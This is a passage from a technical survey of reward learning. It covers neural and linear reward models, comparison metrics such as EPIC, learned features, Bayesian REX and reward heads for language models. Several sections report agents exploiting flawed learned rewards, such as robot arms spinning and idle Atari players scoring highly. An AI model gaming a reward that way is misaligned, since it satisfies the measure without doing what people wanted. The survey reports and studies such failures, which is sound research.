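The agents failed even though they optimised the learned reward well. In the reaching task, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 45 under that reward, and the agent trained on the true reward scored 3 under the same measure. The agent trained on the learned reward also scored higher under it in the other two tasks.

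In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Speed was slightly correlated with true reward in the training data, so the network gave a small positive reward for speed, and the agent spun much faster than any arm in that data. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, so the learned reward was highest when the spoon was behind the person's head.

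All 52,326 training pairs came from 324 trajectories, so the data were less varied than the number of pairs makes them look. The test pairs came from another 60 trajectories, which the researchers generated in the same way. Neither set included an arm spinning at high speed.

Tien and colleagues then varied the setup:

- **Distractor features.** Joint angles and angular velocities don't affect the true reward in the reaching task. The more such inputs they removed, the better the policy became, almost in proportion. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, where the main fault involved a relevant input.
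- **Model capacity.** Larger networks brought steady improvement only in the feeding task with the largest data set. With 780 comparisons, larger networks led to worse policies.
- **Label noise.** They simulated people who err more often on close pairs, weight recent events more heavily, skip pairs in which both trajectories are poor, or give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Accuracy stayed high while policies got much worse. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had seen less data.
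- **Missing causal variables.** When the reward network could not observe all the variables that the preferences depended on, such as where the food was, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same restricted observations, so they were enough for acting well but not for learning the reward.

In the scratching task, the policy improved drastically only when the network received an input that recorded whether the robot had just performed a successful scratch. The obvious improvements were not enough. A simulated running task caused fewer problems. Its true reward depends mainly on forward speed, which the network received directly, and with the larger data sets the learned reward no longer preferred a clearly worse policy.

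Two remedies also failed. Penalising the agent for visiting states unlike the training data didn't help, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty as well. In a preliminary test, the policy was still poor after 50 rounds of new comparisons on the agent's latest behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had reported more encouraging results from collecting comparisons during training.

### Which of these faults a linear reward shares

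Tien and colleagues trained only neural networks, but much of the comparison with a linear reward can be worked out from the linear form. A reward that is linear in the signed difference between spoon and mouth would make the same mistake as the network, because its slope can't change sign at the mouth. The network could have represented that change, but its gradient on that input stayed nearly constant, so it had in effect learned a linear rule. A linear reward with absolute distance as a feature would not need to learn where the slope changes.

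A linear reward also gives weight to distractors that correlate with people's choices. A reader can see such a weight and remove it, but a small one is easy to overlook. For example, if the weight on angular velocity is 0.01 and velocities in the data vary by 5, the feature changes the reward by only 0.05, but spinning an arm at 500 adds 5. To judge a weight, the reader therefore needs to know how far the agent can push the feature, not just how much it varied in the data.

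No reward model, linear or neural, can recover a variable missing from its input. Label noise is less of a problem for a linear reward with the right features, since Bradley–Terry errors average out as answers accumulate. With limited data, though, these errors leave small random weights on irrelevant features, which an agent may exploit. A linear reward's few parameters also protect it from some of the overfitting that hurt the larger networks. But a designer has to supply the scratching feature, because a scratch requires contact, movement and limited force at the same time, and a linear reward can't build that combination from its parts.

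### Comparing rewards of different forms

If the true weights are known, as with simulated people, the most direct comparison is between the learned and true weights. Researchers often use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, called alignment:

$$\alpha = \frac{w' \cdot w^*}{\lVert w' \rVert\,\lVert w^* \rVert}$$

Comparing weights by their alignment works only if both rewards use the same features, so it can't compare a linear reward with a network. It can mislead even when both rewards are linear. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give an example in which a robot trades off path length against jerk. The user's weights are (0.5, 0.5), and two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have an alignment of 0.98 with them. On one route, the first estimate loses 0.08 in true reward and the second loses 0.52. On another route, the first loses 0.17 and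 the second loses nothing.

They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large however close the alignment is to 1. For example, suppose the robot uses the second estimate to choose between two paths whose features differ by $(5k, -7k)$. The estimate scores the first path higher by $0.6 \cdot 5k - 0.4 \cdot 7k = 0.2k$, while the user prefers the second by $k$. Since $k$ can be any positive number, the loss has no upper limit.

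The result depends on features that can grow without limit. The robot's choice is optimal under $w'$, so its loss under $w^*$ is at most $\lVert w^* - w' \rVert$ times the distance between the feature vectors of the best path and the chosen one. If each of the two path features lies between 0 and 1, the loss is at most $0.14 \cdot \sqrt 2 \approx 0.2$. Weight error is therefore a safer guide to loss when the features have known limits.

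Wilde and Alonso-Mora also measured how alignment relates to reward in three robot tasks. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.45, but the correlation was negative for some users and environments. They used random weight vectors as estimates. A real learning algorithm would probably produce closer estimates, so the correlation in practice may differ.

Likelihood and prediction accuracy apply to every form of reward model and need only people's answers, but they measure performance only on the kinds of pairs in the test set. They can be badly misleading, as the experiments of Tien and colleagues show. In the aircraft study, the trees predicted more of the recorded comparisons correctly than the networks on two of the three tasks, yet led to worse policies.

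Another approach measures the distance between two reward functions directly. The best-known measure is EPIC, which Gleave and other researchers proposed in 2020. It first removes differences due to potential-based shaping, then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. It can be computed for any form of reward without training an agent, but it requires a true reward for comparison, and the result depends on the chosen transitions. On the states from reward learning, Tien and colleagues measured a distance of 0.21 for a larger network and 0.23 for a smaller one. On the states that agents reached during reinforcement learning, the distances were 0.71 and 0.60, so the larger network's reward was essentially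 uncorrelated with the true one there, despite being slightly closer to it on the training data.

One can also train an agent on each learned reward and measure its return under the true reward, or have people judge the agent's behaviour. This measures what people ultimately care about, but it takes a full training run for each reward and covers only the environments tested. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that a reward that does well in one environment can do arbitrarily badly in another. In their experiments, the average correlation between training and test performance was 0.44 and 0.48 on two tasks and 0.80 on the third.

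A poor policy may also result from a failure in the reinforcement learning. To rule this out, one can check, as Tien and colleagues did, whether the learned reward scores the poor policy above a good one. A good policy doesn't prove that the reward is accurate. Some agents in the aircraft study did slightly better with a learned reward than with the true one, perhaps because the learned reward gave more helpful guidance along the way.

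## Learning the features first, then weighting them linearly

A reward can keep the linear form even when nobody can write formulas for its features. A neural network learns the features first, and a second stage then fits one weight to each:

$$r(s) = w \cdot \varphi_\psi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\varphi_{\psi,i}(s)$$

Here $\psi$ is the network's internal weights. An ordinary neural reward with a linear last layer has the same form, but it has to learn both $\psi$ and $w$ from one set of demonstrations or comparisons. A two-stage design can learn $\psi$ from another source, freeze it, and then use the demonstrations or comparisons to learn only the $k$ weights in $w$. But the second stage can't correct the features, so two states with the same features get the same reward under every $w$.

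### Teaching one feature at a time

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues have a person teach each feature separately. To teach a robot arm how close its hand is to a laptop, the person places the hand directly above the laptop and guides it outwards until the distance seems safe. The recorded movement is called a feature trace, a sequence of states along which the feature only falls. The person can give this trace without being able to write the formula for the true feature, which in this case was $\max(0.3 - d,\, 0)$, where $d$ is the horizontal distance in metres.

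Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to single states instead of clips. The network should give a higher value to the earlier of any two states in a trace, and its loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \log \sigma\big(\varphi(s) - \varphi(s')\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{equal}} \Big[\log \sigma\big(\varphi(s) - \varphi(s')\big) + \log \sigma\big(\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)\big)\Big]$$

In the first sum, $s$ comes before $s'$ in the same trace. A trace of 31 states, the average length, contains 465 such pairs. They overlap heavily, so they are much less informative than 465 separate judgements, but the person provides them all with one movement of the arm.

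The second sum links different traces by covering pairs of starting states and pairs of end states. It is smallest when the network gives both states in a pair the same value. Without this sum, the network could give one trace much higher values than another, because no ordered pair connects them.

For the car that should drive at moderate speed, one trace could go from a speed of 1.0 down to 0.5 and another from 1.0 up to 1.5. A network trained on both learns a feature that peaks at 1.0, and the reward is then that feature times a positive weight. But the second sum also makes the feature equal at 0.5 and 1.5, which is wrong if the person dislikes driving too fast more than driving too slowly. In such cases, the person can specify the feature's value at the start or end of a trace as a percentage of its full range.

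Once the features are ready, the person demonstrates the task a few times, and maximum-entropy IRL fits the weights. In a second version, the robot already has some features and asks for traces only when a person's correction suggests that one is missing.

### Traces compared with demonstrations alone

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with deep maximum-entropy IRL, which had to learn the whole reward from demonstrations. Both received a raw state of 27 numbers, the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects around it. The true reward depended on the hand's height above the table, then also on its distance from the laptop, and finally also on its distance from a person. They gave deep IRL more data, as the largest budgets show (the state counts are calculated from the average lengths of 31 states per trace and 64 per demonstration):

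| Features in the true reward | Taught features | Deep IRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 traces, 1 demonstration (374 states) | 10 demonstrations (640 states) |
| 2 | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations (748 states) | 20 demonstrations (1,280 states) |
| 3 | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations (1,122 states) | 30 demonstrations (1,920 states) |

They rescaled each learned reward to run from 0 to 1 and measured its mean squared error on 10,000 states across the arm's reach, repeating the training with ten random seeds. With one feature, deep IRL eventually learned a good reward. With two or three, the taught features gave a clearly lower error than deep IRL, which learned roughly where the laptop and the person were but traded the features off badly.

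The difference in behaviour was smaller. Across all three tasks, the trajectories that the two rewards produced did not differ significantly in true reward. A significant difference appeared only when Bobu and colleagues left out the one-feature task, which they decided to do after seeing the first result.

The test also favoured the taught features. Each true reward was an equally weighted sum of the features the person taught, so a linear second stage had exactly the right form. The traces also specified how many features mattered and what they were, which deep IRL had to infer from demonstrations. They covered states that good demonstrations avoid, such as those directly above the laptop. The result therefore supports asking people about features, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the two-stage design and how much from this extra information.

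Freezing a network and adding a linear layer is not enough by itself. Bobu and colleagues also fitted linear rewards to the outputs of one to ten networks with random weights, and these rewards did consistently worse than deep IRL. The test doesn't rule out random features in general, because ten is very few and the theory of wide networks relies on far larger numbers.

Someone still had to choose the network's inputs. The full description of the arm has 97 numbers, many of them redundant. Even with only 36 numbers, covering the 27 positions and the hand's orientation, the network learned some features much worse because it relied on accidental correlations. The main experiments therefore trained each feature on positions alone or orientation alone. A program for choosing between the two was correct about 85% of the time.

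Twelve people with technical backgrounds who didn't know the method then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. When the robot lacked only one feature, a reward with a novice's version of it still beat deep IRL, but a reward built entirely from novices' features had no significant advantage.

Deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm in both tests, and Bobu and colleagues suspect that a flat screen made it hard to judge distances in three dimensions. But experts also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights on the novices' features, so these experiments don't show that a novice can teach both the features and the weights.

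### Adding a learned feature to hand-designed ones

A designer who has some good features may only want a network to supply what is missing. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), a driving reward has four hand-designed features and one learned feature:

$$r(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\varphi_i(s) + w_5\, f_\psi(s)$$

The four features cover speed, heading, keeping to a lane and avoiding the other car. The network $f_\psi$ receives the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car. It has one hidden layer of 100 units and about 600 parameters.

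Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons. For each comparison, Katz and colleagues drew two plausible weight vectors for the four hand-designed features and showed the best trajectory under each. They didn't choose questions by information gain because that criterion produced unrealistic clips, such as a choice between a car that repeatedly hit the other car and one that left the road and reversed. The drivers' answers gave a first estimate of $w_1$ to $w_4$. The program then trained the network on 70 of the 100 answers and adjusted the linear weights every 20 passes through the data.

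For each driver they trained 40 networks, kept the five that best predicted the other 30 answers, and averaged the accuracy of those five on 75 new comparisons. The learned feature raised accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The smallest gain amounts to only one or two answers, but so many drivers would be unlikely to improve by chance if the feature made no difference. The 75 test answers weren't used to select the networks, so the selection doesn't inflate the scores. A single training run might do worse, though, because the gains come from the best eighth of the runs.

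The test provides little evidence about unusual behaviour, because every clip, in training and testing, came from optimising some weighting of the four hand-designed features. People were never asked about manoeuvres that no such weighting favours, including any they might have liked.

The learned feature made the rewards more personal. With the hand-designed features alone, the best trajectories for nearly all drivers were almost identical. With the fifth feature they varied, and all but one stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The exception was the trajectory for the one driver whose answers the fifth feature hadn't helped predict. The hand-designed features had already predicted this driver's answers better than anyone else's, so a network had little left to learn. A designer could guard against such failures by keeping the fifth feature only if it improves accuracy on the validation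 answers.

Katz and colleagues kept the hand-designed features partly to keep the reward interpretable. The network limits this, because it uses the same variables as those features and can duplicate or oppose their effects. For one driver, it learned its own reward for driving straight ahead and its own form of collision avoidance. For some others, it favoured turning right, and the weight on the hand-designed heading feature was large enough to cancel this. Someone who read only that weight would overestimate how much those drivers cared about heading.

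The inputs also limited the learned feature. Distance alone doesn't show which car is in front, so the network gave the same value to positions ahead of and behind the other car. After Katz and colleagues added an input that combined the gap along the road with the difference in speed, the first driver's feature gave higher values to being in front, but this didn't happen for every driver.

The network's output passes through a hyperbolic tangent, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Even if the network is badly wrong in states far from the data, the fifth feature can therefore change the reward of a step by at most $|w_5|$ in either direction.

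Katz and colleagues did not test a reward made only of network features, which they thought might perform well but need too much data to avoid overfitting. Their study shows that four hand-designed features were too few for most drivers, but it does not show how much those four contributed when combined with network features.

### Pretraining the features on other tasks

Features can also come from tasks that need no human judgement. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, did this for five Atari games with a method called Bayesian REX. For each game they had 12 recordings of mediocre play, ranked by the true score, which gives 66 pairs. A network turned the video frames into 64 features and was trained to predict from them which action the player took between two frames, what the next features would be, how much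 time separated two frames, and what the frames looked like. It was also trained on the rankings.

The features depended heavily on the rankings in some games. Without rankings, the agents scored about 180 at best on Beam Rider, compared with over 5,000 for the full method, and 0 on Enduro. They also did badly on Space Invaders, though not on Breakout or Seaquest. Features that help predict a game's next frame don't necessarily capture what makes play good. With rankings but not the other tasks, the agents did well on every game and outscored the full method on Space Invaders, so the extra tasks helped less consistently.

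After this training, the program freezes the features and estimates a full probability distribution over the 64 weights:

1. It runs each recording through the network once and adds up the features, which gives a list of totals $\Phi_\tau$.
2. It starts from a random weight vector of length 1.
3. It proposes a new vector by adding a little random noise and rescaling the result to length 1.
4. It computes how probable the 66 rankings are under the old and the new vector. If the new one makes them more probable, it moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
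5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 many times, and the vectors it visits form a sample from the distribution.

Evaluating each proposal takes only the 12 products $w \cdot \Phi_\tau$, or 768 multiplications. If the hidden layers could also change, each proposal would mean running every frame of every recording through the whole network again. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have taken over ten hours on a graphics processor to draw one sample, because it has to train an agent for every reward it considers.

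Evaluating a policy under all these rewards also takes little computation, because it requires only the policy's feature expectations, as in the method of Abbeel and Ng. The program estimates them by playing the policy 100 times, then computes the return under every sampled $w$. The 5th percentile of these returns is a cautious estimate of the policy's return. Agents that optimised the learned rewards scored higher than the best recording on all five games, though in Seaquest one of the two versions scored only 606 points against 600.

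### When the cautious estimate fails

Brown and colleagues tested whether this estimate could expose policies that exploit the learned reward. The obvious exploit is to do nothing, because in some games an idle player survives until the emulator stops. The table compares idle policies with the best of four policies that the researchers partly trained on the true score.

| Game and policy | True score | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
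|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Seaquest, partly trained | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest, idle | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

In Beam Rider, ranking policies by the mean favours the idle policy, while ranking them by the 5th percentile correctly rules it out. In Breakout, ranking by the 5th percentile also rules out the policy that is by far the best. None of the recordings scored above 32, so they gave no evidence about play that reaches the upper rows of bricks.

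Both results occur because the rankings constrain the weights in only some directions. The 66 comparisons involve only 12 lists of feature totals, whose differences span at most 11 of the weights' 64 dimensions. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 53, the sampled weights reflect only the prior. Any policy, idle or excellent, therefore gets a wide range of predicted returns if its feature totals are large in those directions.

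Seaquest is more worrying, because the idle policy has the highest predicted return even at the 5th percentile. The idle policy and the partly trained policy both have predicted returns of about 0.025 per step, but the idle policy lasts 99,994 steps and the partly trained policy lasts 2,265. This suggests that, under nearly all the sampled weights, the learned reward was in effect a measure of how long the player survived.

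Adding a recording of idle play to the bottom of the ranking corrected the Seaquest estimate, lowering its 5th percentile to −578. In Breakout, adding one recording of the idle policy and one of the best policy ranked both policies correctly. A few well-chosen rankings can fix such errors if someone checks for them.

Freezing the features also leaves out any uncertainty about them. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds depend on good pretraining, accurate rankings and a sampler that explores the distribution quickly enough. They also trained an ensemble of five complete networks, whose features could differ. The ensemble rated the idle Seaquest policy as bad without extra rankings. But in Beam Rider its cautious estimate put the best of the four partly trained policies below the worst, so varying the features wasn't reliably better than freezing them.

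### Naming features in words

In the robot system of Torne and colleagues, people name criteria in words, and these criteria work much like taught features. In a task where a robot moves toast to a plate with a spatula, annotators compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave over 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. Each judgement took less time than an overall preference because annotators gave about five judgements after watching each pair of videos once.

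The criteria can also change as the robot improves. In the early rounds of folding shorts, the annotator checked whether each fold happened, and in later rounds looked at wrinkles and alignment.

Torne and colleagues keep the scores on different criteria separate, arguing that a weighted sum would be easier to exploit and would discard useful detail. In one simulated task, the recordings showed a robot placing parts quickly on the left peg and slowly on the right. When the user asked for high speed and the right peg, the robot placed parts there faster than in any recording. The same policy could switch to the left peg without retraining.

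A version that averaged the scores succeeded in 18% of attempts at a simulated rearrangement task, compared with 84% for the version that kept them separate. The averaging version also trained its policy differently, so averaging may not have caused the gap.

Reasons given in words can also help train an ordinary single reward. According to Torne and colleagues, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) does this by using the reason a person gives for a choice as a direction in an embedding space.

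Language could also help with choosing the inputs, a choice that caused trouble for the robot arm. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask which part of its state matters for a new feature. Torne and colleagues mention *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), which uses language to infer which features of the state are relevant to a person's preference before learning the reward. For a request to keep the cup away from the laptop, such a program might keep the positions of the cup and the laptop and drop the joint angles. This would remove distractors before training starts, but the program could also drop a variable that the reward needs, such as the laptop's position.

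## Reward models for language models: embeddings, attributes and rubrics

A reward model for text scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Most such models start from a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, that has already learned to predict text. The designer removes the layer that outputs the next word and puts a linear head in its place:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h_\theta(x,y)$$

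Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the embedding, usually the last layer's activations at the last word or word fragment, and $\theta$ is the transformer's weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early example, initialized its reward model as a random linear function of the language model's final embedding, on the grounds that a reward model needs to understand language.

The reward is linear if training changes only $w$ and neural if it also changes $\theta$, as with any network that ends in a linear layer.

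### Freezing or fine-tuning the transformer

When the transformer is frozen, the loss for comparisons is convex, as for any linear reward. Training can run each response through the transformer once, save the embeddings and then fit the head in minutes. If the model has 2,048 activations per layer, the head has 2,048 weights. Fine-tuning adjusts up to billions of weights, and every pass through the data sends each response forwards and backwards through the whole network. It can also change the features, but the loss is no longer convex.

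The random starting head also matters more in fine-tuning. For one comparison, let $p$ be the model's probability for the person's choice. The gradients on the embeddings of the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h(x,y_c)} = -(1-p)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h(x,y_r)} = (1-p)\,w$$

The first updates therefore push the two embeddings apart along $w$ while $w$ is still random. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier theory that this can distort the pretrained features and hurt performance on unfamiliar data. The paper's method keeps the original next-word layer beside the reward head and adds a second loss. In the simplest version, this loss falls as the network gives the chosen response a higher probability, which trains the hidden layers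 to stay useful for writing text as well as for judging it.

Frozen features have sometimes already been trained on human judgements. Some designers fine-tune a transformer on comparisons, freeze it, and fit new heads on top, as Banerjee and colleagues did with their ten heads.

### Which predicts people's choices better

One recent result seems to favour the linear model. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, compared a linear reward with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Anthropic-HH, a data set of about 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. The linear model correctly predicted 66% of test comparisons, and GPT-2 62%.

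However, the two models started from different networks. The default features in Gao and Yang's method come from bge-large-en-v1.5, a 2023 embedding model with about 335 million parameters. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and comes in sizes from about 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Gao and Yang don't say which size they used or give a margin of error. A change of network can easily produce a four-point gap. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on the rm-static comparisons without a sparsity penalty, accuracy was 60.5% for Pythia-70M, 66.8% for Llama-3.2-1B and 68.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. Gao and Yang's result shows that a linear reward on good embeddings can beat a fine-tuned older model, which is useful to know when computing power is scarce, but it doesn't show that freezing a network is better than fine-tuning it.

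Yang and colleagues ran a fairer test, using the same network (Gemma-2B) and training data on both sides. They measured accuracy on new comparisons from the same source as the training data and on two outside tests, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Model | Training pairs | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Frozen | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
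| Fine-tuned | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Fine-tuned with text loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Fine-tuned with text loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Fine-tuning outperformed the frozen model on every test. On data from the training source, ten times as much training data improved the fine-tuned model by 3.3 points but didn't improve the frozen model, so the frozen model was limited by what its head could extract from the features. That head was nonlinear, so a linear head on the same embeddings would probably have done no better. On MT-Bench, though, the frozen model was less than two points behind the model with ordinary fine-tuning, so much of what the model learned from fine-tuning was specific to the training source. The text loss helped most on HHH-Alignment, which supports the idea that ordinary fine-tuning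 damages useful features.

### Choosing the layer and the comparisons

A frozen model may do badly because its head takes its input from the wrong layer. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) put linear heads on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images and text. The best layer was never the last one, but 4 layers below the top in the smallest model and 12 below in the two largest. In the 4-billion-parameter model, using the best layer instead of the last improved accuracy by 5.8 points. A plausible reason is that the last layers specialise in choosing the next word. Li and colleagues used a labelled benchmark to choose the layer, so the method needs some human judgements even though the head's training data has none.

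A program made the training data by editing captions from the web. If a caption describes two brown horses beside a red fence, the program changes the fence to blue and treats the original as the preferred response. The two versions have the same author, style and length, and differ only in one fact. A head trained on these pairs, on the 32-billion-parameter model, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a test of human preferences about images and text. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored 65.8% as a judge. Training the head took about a thousandth of the computation of full fine-tuning.

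Freezing the network worked as well as full fine-tuning when the head was trained on these edited captions, but not when it was trained on 15,000 curated pairs of model-written responses. With those pairs, unfreezing the network raised overall accuracy on another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, by 11 points to 61.3%. Overall scores on that benchmark need careful interpretation because results in one category depend heavily on response length. In that category, heads trained on edited captions scored 99.8% with the smallest model and 19% with the 8-billion-parameter model.

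With a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, the effect of the training pairs on a linear head can be written down exactly. As in earlier sections, let $x_j$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, and $p_j$ the model's probability for that choice. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j (1-p_j)\,x_j$$

The head is a weighted sum of the differences between responses, and the pairs that are still hardest to rank correctly get the most weight. Li and colleagues prove a version of this formula for their own loss, but note that the optimiser they used doesn't minimise exactly this objective. If the preferred responses in the data are also longer, $w$ reflects length as well as quality. Li and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they trained a head to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The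 head scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, which is worse than guessing.

### Scores for named attributes

Designers have returned to named features because the activations in an embedding have no names. A language model, instead of a hand-written formula, now computes these features.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM from 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They trained it on ratings as well as comparisons, because comparisons discard information. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gives the same comparison as a pair rated 2 and 3. The model works as follows:

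1. It starts from a Llama-3 8B reward model that had already been fine-tuned on comparisons, with all its layers frozen.
2. A linear layer on the embedding predicts the 19 ratings. Fitting it is ordinary linear regression, which Wang and colleagues ran on a CPU.
3. Most of the predicted ratings rise with verbosity, so the program subtracts a multiple $\lambda_i$ of the verbosity score from each. It chooses $\lambda_i$ so that the correlation with verbosity is zero on a reference data set.
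4. A separate network reads only the prompt and outputs 19 weights $g_i(x)$, which are never negative and add up to 1. Training fits this network to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The final reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big]$$

The weights can vary with the prompt. Safety should get most of the weight when a request might draw out a dangerous answer, and little when the prompt is a maths problem.

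Each $r_i$ is itself a weighted sum of the embedding, $r_i = u_i \cdot h$ (leaving out constants). Substituting this gives

$$R(x,y) = \Big[\sum_i g_i(x)\,(u_i - \lambda_i u_{\text{verbose}})\Big] \cdot h(x,y)$$

For any one prompt, ArmoRM is a linear head on the frozen embedding. Unlike an ordinary head, it has a direction that changes with the prompt and must be a mixture of named attribute directions. A reader can see which attributes counted for a given prompt, but the attribute scores still come from a network that nobody can interpret.

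On RewardBench, a test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and the reward model it was built on scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from harder chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), while the score on easy chat questions fell slightly. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of design and data, since ArmoRM was also trained on eight rated data sets and ten sets of comparisons.

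Nadaf measured the depth at which a reward model's network reaches half of the final score gap between two responses. Skywork, which has a single ordinary head, reached this point at about 90% of its depth for every quality dimension tested. ArmoRM reached it earlier on average, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair, which Nadaf attributes to weights that depend on the prompt.

A language model can also be prompted to score attributes without being trained to do so. Compositional preference models, introduced by Go, Korbak and colleagues in 2023, use such scores and fit one weight per attribute to human comparisons by logistic regression. Like the oldest reward models, they compute a weighted sum of hand-designed features, but the features are defined by prompts instead of formulas.

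### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, often written for one particular prompt. A language model checks a response against each criterion, and the reward is a weighted share of the criteria it meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}, \qquad c_j \in \{0,1\}$$

The person or language model that writes the rubric usually sets the weights too. Because the weights aren't fitted to comparisons, convexity and sample size aren't concerns, but there is also no data to correct a bad weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trains language models with grades of this kind in fields such as medicine, where a program often can't check an answer against a single correct one. It also tries a version in which the grading model reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. This version has no explicit weights, so it no longer has a linear form.

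Setting the weights by hand is as hard here as in Abbeel and Ng's driving example. For example, a rubric for a question about a child's fever might give 5 points for the correct dose of medicine, 5 for saying when to see a doctor, 2 for plain language and −4 for inventing a source. An honest answer that doesn't say when to see a doctor but meets the other criteria scores $7/12 \approx 0.58$, while an answer that covers everything but invents a source scores $8/12 \approx 0.67$. If the author thinks an answer with a fabricated source should never win, the penalty has to be larger than 5 to reverse this ranking, but nothing in the rubric shows that 4 is too small.

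### Adding measured features to the embedding

A hybrid head keeps the embedding and adds a few features that a program can measure. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, use response length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal and the similarity between prompt and response:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h_\theta(x,y) + \phi \cdot f(x,y) + \text{interaction terms}$$

Here $f$ lists the four measurements. The interaction terms let the effect of a refusal, for example, depend on the text. Training sets all the weights and makes small changes to the transformer. On Anthropic-HH, the added features improved all ten networks tested, and the share of pairs the best one ranked correctly rose from 72% to 83%. Adding one feature alone raised it to 78% for toxicity, 77% for similarity, 75% for length and 74% for refusal.

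These gains are surprisingly large. The text determines all four measurements, so in principle they add no information, although the toxicity score brings in what a separate classifier learned from other data. The length result is the hardest to explain, because chosen and rejected responses in this data set have nearly the same average length, 956 and 940 characters. With 8,550 test pairs, chance would shift accuracy by only about half a percentage point, too little to explain the gains. Other groups would need to repeat the result before anyone relied on gains this large.

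### Features from sparse autoencoders

Named features can also come from inside the network. A sparse autoencoder turns an embedding $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, called latents, from which it can approximately rebuild $h$:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad h \approx W_d z + b_d$$

Training a sparse autoencoder keeps most of its latents at zero for any given text, and the few active ones often correspond to something a person can describe. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model, so the score is a weighted sum of latents, $r = w \cdot z$. This model learns from ordinary comparisons, whereas ArmoRM requires people or models to rate each attribute.

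*SparseRM* (2025) keeps only the latents most closely tied to people's preferences, which leaves few weights to learn. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it took latents from one layer of Gemma-2-9b-it and looked up published descriptions of the top ten. Four related directly to whether a statement is correct. The ten included latents for untrue remarks, for disagreement, and for joking and pranks. A negative weight on joking would make sense on TruthfulQA, where playful answers are often false, but it would wrongly lower the reward for a joke that a user had asked for. The descriptions make such faults easy to spot. However, they apply to the network the autoencoder was trained on, and fine-tuning that network further could change what a latent responds to.

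### Separate weights for each person

All the models so far give everyone the same reward. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, such a model can at best satisfy the 51%. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, share the features and give each person $p$ their own weights:

$$r_p(x,y) = w_p \cdot \varphi_\theta(x,y)$$

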